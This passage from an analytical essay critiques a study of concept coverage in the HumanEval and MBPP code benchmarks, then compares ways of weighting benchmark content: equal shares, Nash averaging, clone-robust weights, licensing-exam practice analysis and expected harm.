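The study's other evidence of unfairness comes from the Lorenz curve, which economists use to show how unequally a population shares its income. Here the population is the tasks in a benchmark, or the files in the real projects, and the income is the instances of one knowledge unit. The curve plots the cumulative share of instances, with the tasks or files sorted from fewest instances to most. If they all had the same number, the curve would be a diagonal line. The Gini index is the area between the curve and that diagonal, as a fraction of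 the area under the diagonal. It is 0 when all shares are equal and approaches 1 when one task or file has all the instances.

In the real projects, the index was 0.27 for string manipulation and 0.32 for exception handling, but it was above 0.85 for both in both benchmarks. Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks "lack distributive fairness" relative to real software.

The comparison is unsound because files are much longer than benchmark tasks. If exception handling appeared at random about once every 100 lines in both benchmarks and real projects, about 90% of ten-line tasks would contain none, and the Gini index across those tasks would be 0.91. Files of 500 lines would contain five instances on average, and the index across them would be about 0.25. Both values are close to the reported ones, and the difference between them comes only from length.

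The index also measures how evenly a concept is spread across items, rather than its share of the benchmark. Suppose a benchmark has 90 items on loops and ten on exception handling, each with one instance of its concept. If the two concepts have the same 90/10 split in practice, the benchmark is exactly proportional, but the Gini index for exception handling is 0.9 because 90 of the 100 items have none. Spreading exception handling evenly over every item would lower the index to 0, but would make it harder to tell whether a model's failures were related to exceptions.

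Distributive fairness more directly concerns inequality among the units themselves. The Gini index, calculated across the 20 published shares, is about 0.71 for real projects and 0.81 for each benchmark. Real projects are more even than the benchmarks but still very uneven, with operators and variables making up about half of all instances. The study describes practice as "balanced", but this is true only in comparison with the benchmarks.

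### How the authors added tasks

Ten units were missing from the benchmarks, and an eleventh, exception handling, was almost missing. For each of the eleven, the researchers found the project files with the most instances of the unit and gave them to GPT-4o-mini one at a time as source material. They instructed it to write a task that required the unit, with a solution and at least five test cases.

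GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, then judged whether each task's solution suited its description. The detector had to find the target unit in the solution, and the solution had to run without errors and pass its own tests. If a task failed any of these checks, GPT-4o-mini tried again up to five times before moving on to another file. Two of the authors also read 110 tasks, ten for each unit, and found every description meaningful and consistent with its unit.

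GPT-4o-mini wrote tasks in rounds of five per unit. After each round, the authors tested whether the enlarged benchmark still differed significantly from practice, and they stopped when it didn't. By then they had 440 new tasks, an average of 40 per unit, which brought HumanEval to 604 tasks and MBPP to 1,414. Object-oriented programming rose from 0% to 8.26% of instances in the enlarged HumanEval, almost exactly its share in practice, while operators fell from 40.21% to 30.79%.

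The stopping rule was poor. The authors used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which here ranks the 20 units by the size of the difference between their shares in the benchmark and in practice, then compares the total rank of the positive differences with that of the negative ones. A large imbalance suggests that one set of values is generally higher than the other. But because these values are shares of a whole, a benchmark with too much of some units must have too little of others, so the two totals can be similar however bad the match is.

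The authors report that both original benchmarks differed significantly from practice, but the published medians don't reproduce that result. The rank totals are 91 and 119 for HumanEval (p ≈ 0.6) and 87 and 123 for MBPP (p ≈ 0.5), so neither difference is close to significant. If the authors had applied the rule to those figures, they would have stopped before adding any tasks.

They also cite the test's non-significant result as evidence that the enlarged benchmarks closely reflect practice. A non-significant result means only that the test didn't detect a difference, which is common with 20 pairs. The fall in the Jensen-Shannon distance is much better evidence, and recalculating the distance from the published shares confirms it.

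### What the lower scores measure

The seven models date from around 2024. The authors scored them with pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts at a task passes all its tests. The pass@1 scores were:

| Model | HumanEval | New tasks | HumanEval with added tasks | MBPP | MBPP with added tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
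| Llama 3 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Granite 3 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| StarCoder2 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mixtral | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

Every model did worse on the enlarged benchmarks. Across one, three and five attempts, scores fell by 12.54% to 44.82% of their original level on HumanEval and by about 4% to 15% on MBPP. The models' ranking also changed. Gemma 3 overtook GPT-4o-mini on HumanEval, and GPT-3.5-Turbo dropped from joint fourth to sixth.

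Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues infer that the original benchmarks overestimated the models because those benchmarks tested only a few units. That may well be true, but the new tasks differ from the old ones in more than their concepts. The prompt asked for tasks of "medium to hard" difficulty with at least six to eight sub-goals each, while a typical MBPP problem is a single sentence. Models would probably have scored lower on long, hard tasks about loops and variables too. The researchers could have separated the two effects by using the same prompt to write tasks on the common units, but they did not do so.

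Differences among the new tasks are better evidence that concepts matter, because one prompt template produced all of these tasks. GPT-4o-mini passed 83% of the tasks on generators but only 20% on exception handling and 12% on file handling. No model passed more than a third of the tasks on either exception handling or file handling.

Even here, some of the numbers look odd. Five models scored exactly 0.82 on generators, including StarCoder2 and Mixtral, though Mixtral scored 0.09 or less on eight of the other ten units. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 0.00 on generators, despite having beaten StarCoder2 by ten points on HumanEval. It may be that most of the generator tasks were easy, a few had tests that hardly any answer could pass, and GPT-3.5-Turbo failed because of something like the format of its answers.

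GPT-4o-mini's own results also raise doubts about the tests. It wrote all the new tasks and their solutions, but solved fewer than half of the tasks when given only the descriptions. It had worked from a source file and produced each solution together with its tests, so the two could agree on details missing from the description. In one published example, the task is to list products with valid discounts, and the test requires the text "ProductB: 150", a format the description doesn't specify. In another, the first line of the function gives the return type as a list of integers, but the description and the test call for a single total.

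Faults like these can greatly lower a model's score. In *Benchmarking the Quantum Leap*, Seefried, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) audited benchmarks for quantum computing code, including a new one of their own. GPT-6 Astra scored 0% on one topic in the new benchmark. When the auditors removed checks on quantities that the prompts had never specified, the same answers scored 94.1%. Nobody has published a similar audit of the 440 Python tasks, so it is unknown how much of the models' difficulty with exceptions and files comes from the tests.

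The lower scores are also hard to attribute to a more realistic mix of concepts, because the enlarged HumanEval matches real projects in each unit's share of instances, while models are scored by task. The 440 new tasks make up 73% of the enlarged benchmark, and each centres on one of 11 units that together account for 17% of instances in real projects. The instance shares still match because every new task also contains many operators, variables and other common units, which keeps the shares of the 11 units down.

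The right count depends on how failures arise. If most real programming jobs involve a class, a file or an exception somewhere, 73% could be closer to the truth than 17%. But the study compares only how often each unit appears in code, not how often jobs need it.

The two counts lead to very different expectations. Going from the original HumanEval to the enlarged one moves about 22% of the instances from some units to others. If a score were simply an average of accuracies weighted by instances, it could fall by at most 22 points, even for a model that went from always right to always wrong. GPT-4o-mini fell by 26 points and GPT-3.5-Turbo by 31. The enlarged MBPP is almost exactly as close to practice as the enlarged HumanEval, yet GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 0.53 on one and 0.38 on the other. Two benchmarks can both have a realistic mix by this measure and disagree by 15 points about the same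 model. (Re-weighting the results for each unit would be another way to estimate performance in practice.)

The published scores also don't fit the stated number of tasks. Adding 440 tasks with a pass rate of 0.17 to 164 tasks with a pass rate of 0.69 should give GPT-3.5-Turbo an overall pass rate of about 0.31, not the published 0.38. The other models' scores also suggest that roughly 260 tasks were added, for both benchmarks. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The reported drops would have been larger with all 440 tasks, so the discrepancy doesn't exaggerate the paper's finding, but it makes the exact percentages hard to rely on.

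The researchers acknowledge several limits. Unlike much real code, their tasks don't depend on other classes or modules. They chose source files by how often a unit appeared, not by which of its capabilities the code used, and they considered differences in difficulty among those capabilities outside the study's scope. The batch size of five may have affected the final number of tasks. They also studied only one language and two benchmarks.

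### HumanEval and current models in late 2026

The results for individual models are now mainly of historical interest, because HumanEval can no longer separate the best systems. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models score close to its ceiling and their scores can't be told apart statistically. They found signs of this in nearly half of the 60 benchmarks they studied, and give HumanEval as an example of one that saturated quickly. Seefried and colleagues measured 98.7% for GPT-6 Astra on a version of HumanEval adapted for quantum computing.

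Current models also do well on much more demanding work. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), which tests code for simulating physical structures, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a working function on its first attempt 87.1% of the time. *Zero2Repo* (2026) tests whether models can build whole code repositories from scratch. GPT-6 Astra, working through OpenAI's Codex program, scored at least 96.3% on each of the first 17 tasks. A repository is hard to build without classes, files or error handling, so the 2024-era models' low scores on those units are a poor guide to what the best models can do now. But neither benchmark reports accuracy by knowledge unit, so a current model's overall score could still hide a weak spot.

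Replacing HumanEval with more realistic tasks hasn't settled which benchmark to use. SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix reported problems in real software, became a standard measure after its release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) described it as increasingly contaminated, meaning its material had leaked into models' training data, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

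The study's findings about what HumanEval contains remain more useful than its model scores, because the 164 tasks haven't changed since 2021 and researchers still use them on smaller models. *Sharpen Without Search* (October 2026) used HumanEval to check whether a training method based only on mathematics questions also improved programming. The score of one small open model, Qwen3-8B-Base, rose from 76.5% to 81.9%. HumanEval's solutions contain no object-oriented programming, so the same training could have made the model worse at writing classes without lowering that score.

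## The case for covering every concept equally

Supporters of equal coverage argue that a public benchmark has no single pattern of use to match, and that people also read benchmarks to find out what a model can't do. If training made a model worse at writing classes, a benchmark with as many items on classes as on loops would show it. Proportional coverage is still the right choice for predicting how well a model will do in one known pattern of use.

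### Different users and unknown uses

Suppose that 90% of all requests are about loops and 10% are about exception handling. Model A succeeds on 90% of the loop requests and 40% of the exception requests, so its proportional score is 85. If every user has that same mix of requests, each sees a success rate of 85%. If instead nine users in ten ask only about loops and the tenth asks only about exceptions, most users see 90% and the rest see 40%, but the proportional score is still 85.

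No single set of weights suits all these users, but equal weights limit how poorly the score can fit any of them. For someone who uses only one concept, all the weight on the other concepts is misplaced. With 90/10 weights, 90% of the weight is misplaced for a user who asks only about exceptions, while with equal weights, 50% is misplaced for either kind of user. In general, the largest share that can be misplaced is 1 minus the smallest concept weight. With C concepts, the smallest weight can't exceed 1/C, so equal weights minimize the worst case.

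This guarantee weakens quickly as the list of concepts grows. With the 20 knowledge units from the Python study, equal weighting still puts 95% of the weight on irrelevant units for someone who uses only one. Such a specialist learns little from a total over 20 concepts, however the designers weight it, and would do better to look up the result for the one they use.

Benchmark designers often don't know who the users will be. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built *LoCoBench*, a benchmark for programming tasks that involve large amounts of code. They generated 100 software projects in each of ten programming languages and turned each project into eight tasks, so every language has 800 of the 8,000 tasks. Each of the four difficulty levels also has 25% of the tasks. They say they split the tasks equally between languages to avoid "bias toward any particular programming paradigm". But their overall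 score weights the criteria for good work unequally, with 40% for software engineering quality, 30% for functional correctness, 20% for code quality and 10% for the use of long contexts.

The reasoning behind equal shares comes from the principle of indifference, which John Maynard Keynes named in 1921. Under this principle, someone with no reason to think one possibility more likely than another should give them equal probabilities. A more general rule is to choose the most even distribution that fits what is known, which is the one with the most entropy. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, derive equal weights from this rule for tasks that are all equally different from one another.

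Designers usually know something about how often concepts are used, though. Anyone who designs a Python benchmark knows that programs use variables far more than closures. Equal weights leave out that knowledge, which is why equal shares were so far from practice in Jensen-Shannon distance.

### Finding weaknesses

The argument from diagnosis doesn't depend on ignorance. Model A's developers can't tell from an overall score of 85 what they should fix, but they can from a score of 40% on exception handling, provided that the score is reliable. If a model's true accuracy on a concept is a, and the benchmark has n items on it, the typical error of the measured accuracy is

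√( a × (1 − a) / n )

With 90 loop items and 10 exception-handling items, the typical error in Model A's score is 3.2 percentage points on loops and 15.5 on exceptions. With 50 of each, it is 4.2 and 6.9. Moving 40 items to the rare concept raises the error on loops by one point and lowers it on exceptions by more than eight, although it makes an estimate of success in ordinary use slightly less precise.

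Accuracy can differ widely between concepts. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of MATH, a set of mathematics problems, in which accuracy ranged from 27% to 74% across topics and was 54% overall.

Extra items on a rare concept are worthwhile only if results on common concepts don't already predict how models will do on it. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that common concepts often do predict this. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. They sorted the 17 benchmarks that tested capabilities under four concepts, including reasoning and knowledge. Rankings often agreed as strongly between benchmarks for different capabilities as between benchmarks for the same one. If that held for all concepts,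 changing their weights would seldom change which model came first.

The agreement between "reasoning" and "knowledge" rankings probably doesn't hold widely. The open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and such large differences in size tend to make all rankings look alike. People usually choose between models of similar strength, where a weakness in one concept matters more. "Reasoning" and "knowledge" are also very broad categories, so their agreement is weak evidence that skill with loops predicts skill with exceptions.

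Developers often report accuracy on BBQ as their only measure of social bias, but Desai and colleagues also found that BBQ ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks. A designer who included BBQ to give bias an equal share might in effect be giving reasoning a second share.

### Face datasets and the Gender Shades audit

The best-known demonstration of what a balanced test set can reveal is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), a study of software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. Buolamwini and Gebru found that 79.6% of the people in IJB-A and 86.2% of those in Adience, two existing face benchmarks, had lighter skin. They then collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, chosen because their parliaments had high proportions of women. In 2017 they tested commercial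 systems from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on these photographs.

| Group | Share of IJB-A (%) | Share of Adience (%) | Share of new set (%) | Microsoft error (%) | Face++ error (%) | IBM error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 4.4 | 7.4 | 21.3 | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 16.0 | 6.4 | 25.0 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 20.2 | 44.6 | 23.3 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
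| Lighter-skinned men | 59.4 | 41.6 | 30.3 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Overall error rates on the new set were 6.3% for Microsoft, 10.0% for Face++ and 12.1% for IBM. If the set had used IJB-A's mix of people and each group's error rate had stayed the same, the overall rates would have been about 2.2%, 3.3% and 5.1%. A company could have published any of those figures without anyone suspecting that its system misclassified a fifth or a third of darker-skinned women.

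Photographs from the African parliaments were often of lower quality, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, whose photographs were consistent and included people with many skin types. The pattern was the same there, and all of Microsoft's errors were on darker-skinned women.

The balanced composition only partly explains why the gap became visible. IJB-A has about 22 darker-skinned women, so an error rate of 35% measured on them would typically be off by about 10 points. The new set has about 270, which reduces that to 3 points. But Adience has about 160, which would keep it under 4 points. Researchers could have found a gap this large with Adience if it had included skin-type labels and they had reported the groups separately. The three systems also rank in the same order under all three mixes, so equal weights alone would not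 have changed a buyer's choice.

The three companies named in the first audit updated their systems within seven months. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) then repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* and found that the companies' overall error had fallen by 5.72 to 8.3 percentage points, and their error for darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, had error rates of 31.37% and 22.50% for darker-skinned women. This is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that publishing a result for one group put pressure on the companies to improve it.

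### Audits of concept coverage

In *ConceptPsy*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2023) later ran a similar audit for missing concepts on two collections of Chinese exam questions, C-EVAL and CMMLU. They defined the coverage rate as the number of concepts a benchmark tests divided by the number the subject requires. CMMLU's 232 psychology questions covered 59% of textbook chapters. Across seven randomly chosen C-EVAL subjects, coverage averaged 54%, ranging from 31% for computer networks to 76% for high school history. These rates are approximate because OpenAI's GPT-4 sorted the questions into chapters and, for the C-EVAL subjects, also wrote the list of required chapters.

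The accuracy of GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, ranged from 0% to 100% across the psychology chapters, with a standard deviation of 34 points. Much of that spread could be chance, because with five questions per chapter, even a model equally good at everything would show a standard deviation of about 22 points.

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark that covers every concept. Eight graduate students spent a month listing 1,383 psychology concepts from the requirements of China's national postgraduate entrance examination. GPT-4 wrote four questions on each, and professional psychologists removed or corrected the bad ones. Of the 5,532 questions, 4,573 remained. The reviewers kept 94% of those on the history of psychology but only 70% of those on clinical psychology and counselling, so the final coverage was somewhat unequal.

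Three or four questions are too few to measure accuracy on one concept, since the typical error can be more than 25 points. The researchers sensibly reported results by chapter instead. Even strong Chinese models of the time, with overall scores close to GPT-4's 84%, scored as much as 50 points lower on some chapters than on others. They did worst on chapters that needed mathematics, such as statistical inference.

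Bohacek and colleagues drew their concepts from inside a language model. As a model processes text, it turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers. Researchers can train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each list using only a few features from a large set. This restriction encourages each feature to respond to one recognisable theme. A language model then labels each feature, for example "Historical date and time period formatting". The main analysis used more than 45,000 labelled features from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, as its list of concepts.

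To measure coverage, the researchers ran the text of each benchmark item through the model and recorded each feature's average activation over the item's tokens. For each feature, they summed these averages over all the items and divided by the average sum for all features, so a score of 1 means average coverage. They did this for ten benchmarks, on subjects such as mathematics, factual knowledge and social bias, and averaged the results, weighting each benchmark equally.

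A few concepts had far more coverage than the rest, including one for discussions of English Premier League football, "especially about Manchester teams". All ten benchmarks missed the same 314 concepts, about 1% of the list, including regulatory compliance and an AI assistant's explanations of its own limitations. In a separate analysis of SWE-bench, compilation and computer security were among the least covered concepts. None of the 12 projects in SWE-bench is a compiler or a security tool, so the method had found a real gap.

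These results are better for suggesting what to add than for setting shares. A feature can be active because an item's text touches on a concept, even if the item doesn't test it. Another language model rated between 4.9% and 34.5% of the concepts on the Llama list as relevant, depending on the benchmark, and no designer would want equal shares for the rest. The list also depends on the autoencoder. The one the researchers used for Gemma 2 2B had far fewer concepts and divided the same subject matter more coarsely, so equal shares on one list would be unequal on the other.

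### How the division of concepts changes their shares

The main objection to equal coverage is that a concept's share depends on how the designers divide the list. On a list of 20 concepts, each gets 5%. If the designers split "loops" into "for loops" and "while loops", each of the 21 concepts gets 4.8%, and loops get 9.5% in total. Splitting one of C concepts in two raises its share from 1/C to 2/(C + 1), which is nearly double when the list is long. Real frequencies don't have this problem because they add up. If for loops make up 3% of a program and while loops 1%, loops make up 4% however the designers list them.

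Divisions like this can decide which model ranks first. Model A beats Model B only when loops have more than 80% of the weight, so it loses if "loops" and "exception handling" are the only two concepts and each gets half the weight. If the designers list five kinds of loop and keep exception handling as one concept, loops get five-sixths of the weight and A wins by 81.7 to 80, although the models are the same and nobody has claimed that loops matter more.

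Philosophers call this the partition problem for the principle of indifference. Someone who knows nothing about a book's colour could give "red" a probability of one-half if the options are red and not red, or one-third if they are red, blue and any other colour. The principle gives an answer only after someone has chosen the list of options, and knowing nothing about the colour gives them no reason to choose one list over another.

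Existing benchmarks have the same difficulty. LoCoBench lists JavaScript and TypeScript separately, although TypeScript is an extension of JavaScript, so the two together get 20% of the tasks. Counting them as one language, and C and C++ as another, would have left eight languages with 12.5% each. ConceptPsy aims for the same number of questions per concept. It has 183 concepts in general psychology and 56 in clinical psychology and counselling, so these subjects get 13.2% and 3.4% of the questions respectively. Dividing the questions equally among the 12 subjects would have given each 8.3%.

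Designers can limit their freedom by taking the list of concepts from an outside authority, as Zhang and colleagues did with the entrance examination. This makes it harder to favour a particular model, but people who write a syllabus divide a subject to make it easy to teach, and the divisions may not be equally important. Designers could also give each broad subject an equal share and divide that share among its concepts. Splitting a concept would then change only the shares within its subject, but the shares would still depend on the list of subjects.

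The objection weakens the argument from diagnosis much less. Splitting loops into several concepts changes their weight in the total score, but it doesn't change a model's accuracy on exception handling, as long as the number of items on exceptions stays the same.

### Nash averaging

The technical replies to the objection are methods for detecting nearly identical entries on a list and making them share their weight. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with three models, here called X, Y and Z, and a benchmark that originally has tasks 1, 2 and 3a. Someone then adds 3b, a minor variant of 3a.

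| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3a | Task 3b | Average without 3b | Average with 3b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 89 | 93 | 76 | 77 | 86.0 | 83.8 |
| Y | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 85.0 | 84.8 |
| Z | 79 | 74 | 99 | 98 | 84.0 | 87.5 |

Adding the variant reverses the ranking because it gives the one skill at which Z excels half the weight instead of a third.

Their solution, Nash averaging, takes the task weights from an imaginary game. One player chooses a mix of models and wants a high score, while the other chooses a mix of tasks and wants a low one. In equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own mix. The second player's equilibrium mix sets the weights, and each model's rating is its weighted average score across the tasks. If there are several equilibrium mixes, the method uses the most even one.

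For the three original tasks, the equilibrium puts 69.7% of the weight on task 1, none on task 2 and 30.3% on task 3a. X and Z both score 85.06, and Y scores 85.00. An exact copy of 3a would take half of its 30.3% and leave every score the same. The near-copy 3b happens to get no weight, so adding it doesn't change the scores either.

Balduzzi and colleagues state as a theorem that redundant copies never make a difference, but this can fail when more than one set of weights is in equilibrium. With Models A and B, any weights that give loops 80% or less are in equilibrium. The most even choice is 50/50, which gives A a score of 65. If loops appear twice on the list, the most even choice is a third for each entry, and A's score rises to 73.3. Even so, no number of copies can put A ahead of B, because no model can score above the equilibrium value, which here is B's 80. Nash averaging therefore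 protects first place, which a plain average doesn't.

However, the method gives no weight to Task 2, even though that task resembles neither of the others. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) criticises the method because it may judge models on only a few tasks even when plenty of data is available. The paper also objects that designers cannot give important tasks more weight. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that their method takes control away from the user.

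The weights also depend on which models are in the comparison. Removing Z raises task 2's weight from zero to about 29%, though the task itself is the same. Two tasks count as redundant when each model does equally well on both, whether or not they test the same thing. A task on loops and a task on contract law would then share their weight, just as tasks on "for" and "while" loops would, if each model scored the same on both.

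When Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to 20 agents (including a human baseline) on 54 Atari games, the human tied for first with the best programs. They concluded that earlier reports of better-than-human performance came from a selection of games that suited the programs. That is plausible, but the method tends to produce ties at the top because the opponent keeps adding weight to whatever tasks the leading model finds hardest.

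*Deviation Ratings* (2025) describes Nash averaging as a rediscovery of maximal lotteries, a method from voting theory, extended to more general kinds of score. It also explains why the approach still appeals for evaluating language models, which have to answer a huge variety of overlapping prompts. If duplicate prompts don't distort the results, evaluators can include all their data without first deciding which prompts are duplicates.

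### Clone-robust weights

Berriaud and Wattenhofer object that guarantees about exact copies are "very brittle", because they may no longer apply once a copy differs slightly from the original. Real duplicates are rarely exact. In their method, the designer specifies how different the tasks are by placing each one as a point in a space where similar tasks are close together, without using the models' scores.

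The method then draws a ball of radius r around each task. Every location inside at least one ball has one vote, which it splits equally among all the tasks within distance r. A task's weight is its share of the votes:

weight of task x = (1 / V) × ∫ 1 / k(z) dz

The integral covers every location z within r of x, k(z) is the number of tasks within r of z, and V is the total volume the balls cover. A task with no close neighbours gets all the votes in its ball, while two near-copies split most of theirs.

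Suppose the four tasks lie along a line, so each ball is a segment, and let each segment have width 1. Tasks 1, 2 and 3a are far apart, and 3b is 0.1 away from 3a. Tasks 1 and 2 get one vote each. Tasks 3a and 3b each get 0.1 for the part of their segment that doesn't overlap, plus half of the 0.9 overlap, for a total of 0.55 each. Dividing by the sum of all votes, 3.1, gives weights of 32.3%, 32.3%, 17.7% and 17.7%.

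| Weights for the four tasks | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 83.8 | 84.8 | 87.5 |
| Nash averaging | 85.1 | 85.0 | 85.1 |
| Clone-robust, with 3b close to 3a | 85.9 | 84.8 | 84.3 |

The clone-robust weights restore the original order without dropping any task. Berriaud and Wattenhofer prove that, for straight-line distances, their method gives every task some weight and treats symmetrically placed tasks alike. Similar tasks get similar weights, and small changes to the tasks change the weights only slightly. Adding a near-copy has almost no effect on the relative weights of tasks at least 2r away, and its effect on their actual weights approaches zero as the copy approaches the original.

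Clone-robust weights don't guarantee that a group of near-copies will keep exactly the weight of the original, and no method can guarantee this along with the other properties. If a benchmark has one isolated task and a tight cluster of three, the cluster should get half the weight. If the three are equally far apart, each should get a sixth. If two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, they should get an eighth each and the third a quarter. But when the whole cluster is tiny, all three are near-copies in both arrangements, so none of them should have twice the weight of another. Clone-robust weights avoid this conflict by letting a cluster's total grow a little, as it did above, from 33.3% to 35.5%.

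The result depends on the distances and the radius, both of which Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave to the designer. In the example, Z moves back into first place if 3b is more than about 0.32 from 3a instead of 0.1. A designer who used this method for programming concepts would still have to decide how different for loops are from while loops. The advantage over a plain list is that the designer can choose a degree of difference instead of calling them "the same" or "separate", and two designers who disagree slightly about the distance will get nearly the same weights.

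## The case for weighting by harm or by the worst served

Proportional coverage treats every failure as equally bad, and equal coverage treats every concept as equally important, so neither accounts for how much harm a failure does or who suffers it. Some critics would give more weight to concepts where failures are dangerous. Others would judge a model by the concept or group of people it serves worst.

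### How licensing examinations set their content weights

Professional licensing bodies have dealt with rare but dangerous tasks for decades. A nurse may go months without seeing a severe allergic reaction but must know how to respond to one. An examination weighted only by how often tasks occur would hardly test that knowledge.

Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, describe the usual method, practice analysis. Experts list a profession's tasks, and a representative sample of practitioners rates each one, for example on how often they do it and how important it is. Test developers use these ratings to decide how much of the examination each area should get. They still have to use judgement, because some tasks may not suit the examination format.

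According to *The Life Cycle of the NCLEX Test Plan*, the National Council of State Boards of Nursing plans US nursing examinations by surveying thousands of newly licensed nurses about the frequency and importance of their activities, and it reviews the test plans every three years. Its most recent survey of registered nurses is the *2024 RN Practice Analysis* (2025).

Test developers then need a formula that combines frequency with criticality, which is how much it matters that the practitioner gets the task right. In 1989 Michael Kane and colleagues proposed multiplying the two. The American Board of Pediatrics has traditionally done the same, according to Brucia, Foley and Dwyer (2023), in *Advancements in Job Analysis*, who also give an additive formula that counts criticality twice. The two formulas can put tasks in a very different order, as these invented ratings on a scale from 1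 to 5 show:

| Task | Frequency | Criticality | Frequency × criticality | Frequency + 2 × criticality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring blood pressure | 5 | 2 | 10 (37%) | 9 (30%) |
| Adjusting a dose of medicine | 4 | 3 | 12 (44%) | 10 (33%) |
| Treating a severe allergic reaction | 1 | 5 | 5 (19%) | 11 (37%) |

The rare, dangerous task gets the smallest share of the examination under multiplication and the largest under addition.

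Both formulas have technical faults. The multiplied result depends on where the scale starts. If the survey labels the same five answers 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the allergic reaction scores 0 × 4 = 0 and disappears from the examination. The additive formula keeps the same order after relabelling, but it would give weight to a task that nobody performs if raters thought it critical.

In *Validating the Test Plan Specifications*, O'Neill, Peabody and colleagues (2019) calculated seven sets of shares for the content categories of the American Board of Family Medicine's certification examination. The sets ranged from frequency alone to criticality alone, with additive mixes of the two in between. They took the frequency of each diagnosis from a national survey of visits to doctors, and asked a panel of family doctors how critical it was to diagnose and treat each condition.

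The existing shares correlated at 0.90 with the frequency-only version and 0.50 with the criticality-only version. The first figure is unsurprising, since the board had based the existing shares on an earlier round of the same survey. The frequency-only and criticality-only shares correlated at 0.65 with each other, so the choice between them would noticeably change the examination. O'Neill and colleagues concluded that this choice is a policy decision that data can inform but not settle.

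Their method also brings back the main problem with equal coverage. They gave each diagnosis code a criticality value and added up the values within each category. Splitting one diagnosis into two equally critical codes would therefore double its contribution to the total, even though the patients and their illnesses stayed the same.

### Weighting by expected harm

Multiplication avoids that problem if designers use actual frequencies and amounts of harm in place of ratings. Let p_c be the fraction of requests that concern concept c, h_c the average harm from a failure on it, and a_c the model's accuracy. The expected harm per request is

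H = Σ p_c × h_c × (1 − a_c)

and the matching concept weights are

w_c = (p_c × h_c) / Σ (p_j × h_j)

where the sum in the second formula runs over all the concepts. With these weights, the score has a clear meaning. It is the share of the possible harm that the model avoids, compared with a model that fails every time. Splitting a concept in two leaves the total weight of its parts unchanged, because the expected harms of the parts add up to that of the whole.

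The formula also shows which assumptions about harm would justify the other rules. Proportional coverage gives the right weights if all failures are equally harmful. When loops make up 90% of use and exception handling 10%, equal coverage gives the right weights only if a failure on exceptions is nine times as harmful as a failure on loops. Someone who defends equal coverage on safety grounds should be able to explain why that ratio is roughly right.

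Real quantities also vary far more than ratings do. Suppose a clinic measures blood pressure 1,000 times a year, adjusts doses 200 times and treats one severe allergic reaction. The most common task is then 1,000 times as frequent as the rarest, compared with five times on the rating scale above. If a failure at these tasks causes 1, 10 and 5,000 units of harm respectively, the expected-harm weights are 12.5%, 25% and 62.5%.

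Even a very rare concept can therefore deserve a large weight. If one kind of request makes up only one in a million, but failing at it does a million times the usual harm, it deserves about half the total weight. A random sample of requests would almost certainly contain none, so the designers have to add such cases deliberately.

AI developers already over-sample difficult cases when they test for safety, as OpenAI does with its adversarial tests and "challenging prompts". This is a sensible way to find failures, but the failure rate in the resulting set isn't the rate users will experience.

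Concept weights are also too coarse when two errors on the same concept do very different amounts of harm. *Measuring the right thing* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2025) discusses a bank that uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan. In simulation studies, the most harmful error for applicants was a loan they couldn't repay, which left them worse off than a refusal would have. In medical diagnosis, the most harmful error may instead be missing an illness. Plain accuracy counts false positives and false negatives the same.

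Examiners can deal with this by singling out critical errors, mistakes serious enough to suggest that a candidate isn't competent to practise. *An Empirical Evaluation of Using Domain Critical Errors in a Performance Assessment* (2017) examines this approach for tests in which candidates carry out a task. A code benchmark could similarly deduct more for an answer that deletes a user's files than for one that stops with an error message.

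### Disagreement about severity

Anyone with access to the data can check a frequency, but severity is partly a matter of judgement. In the clinic example, if raters put the harm from a badly treated allergic reaction at 500 units instead of 5,000, the weight given to allergic reactions falls from 62.5% to 14.3%. A developer who wanted a particular model to win could defend a severity estimate that favours it more easily than a false count.

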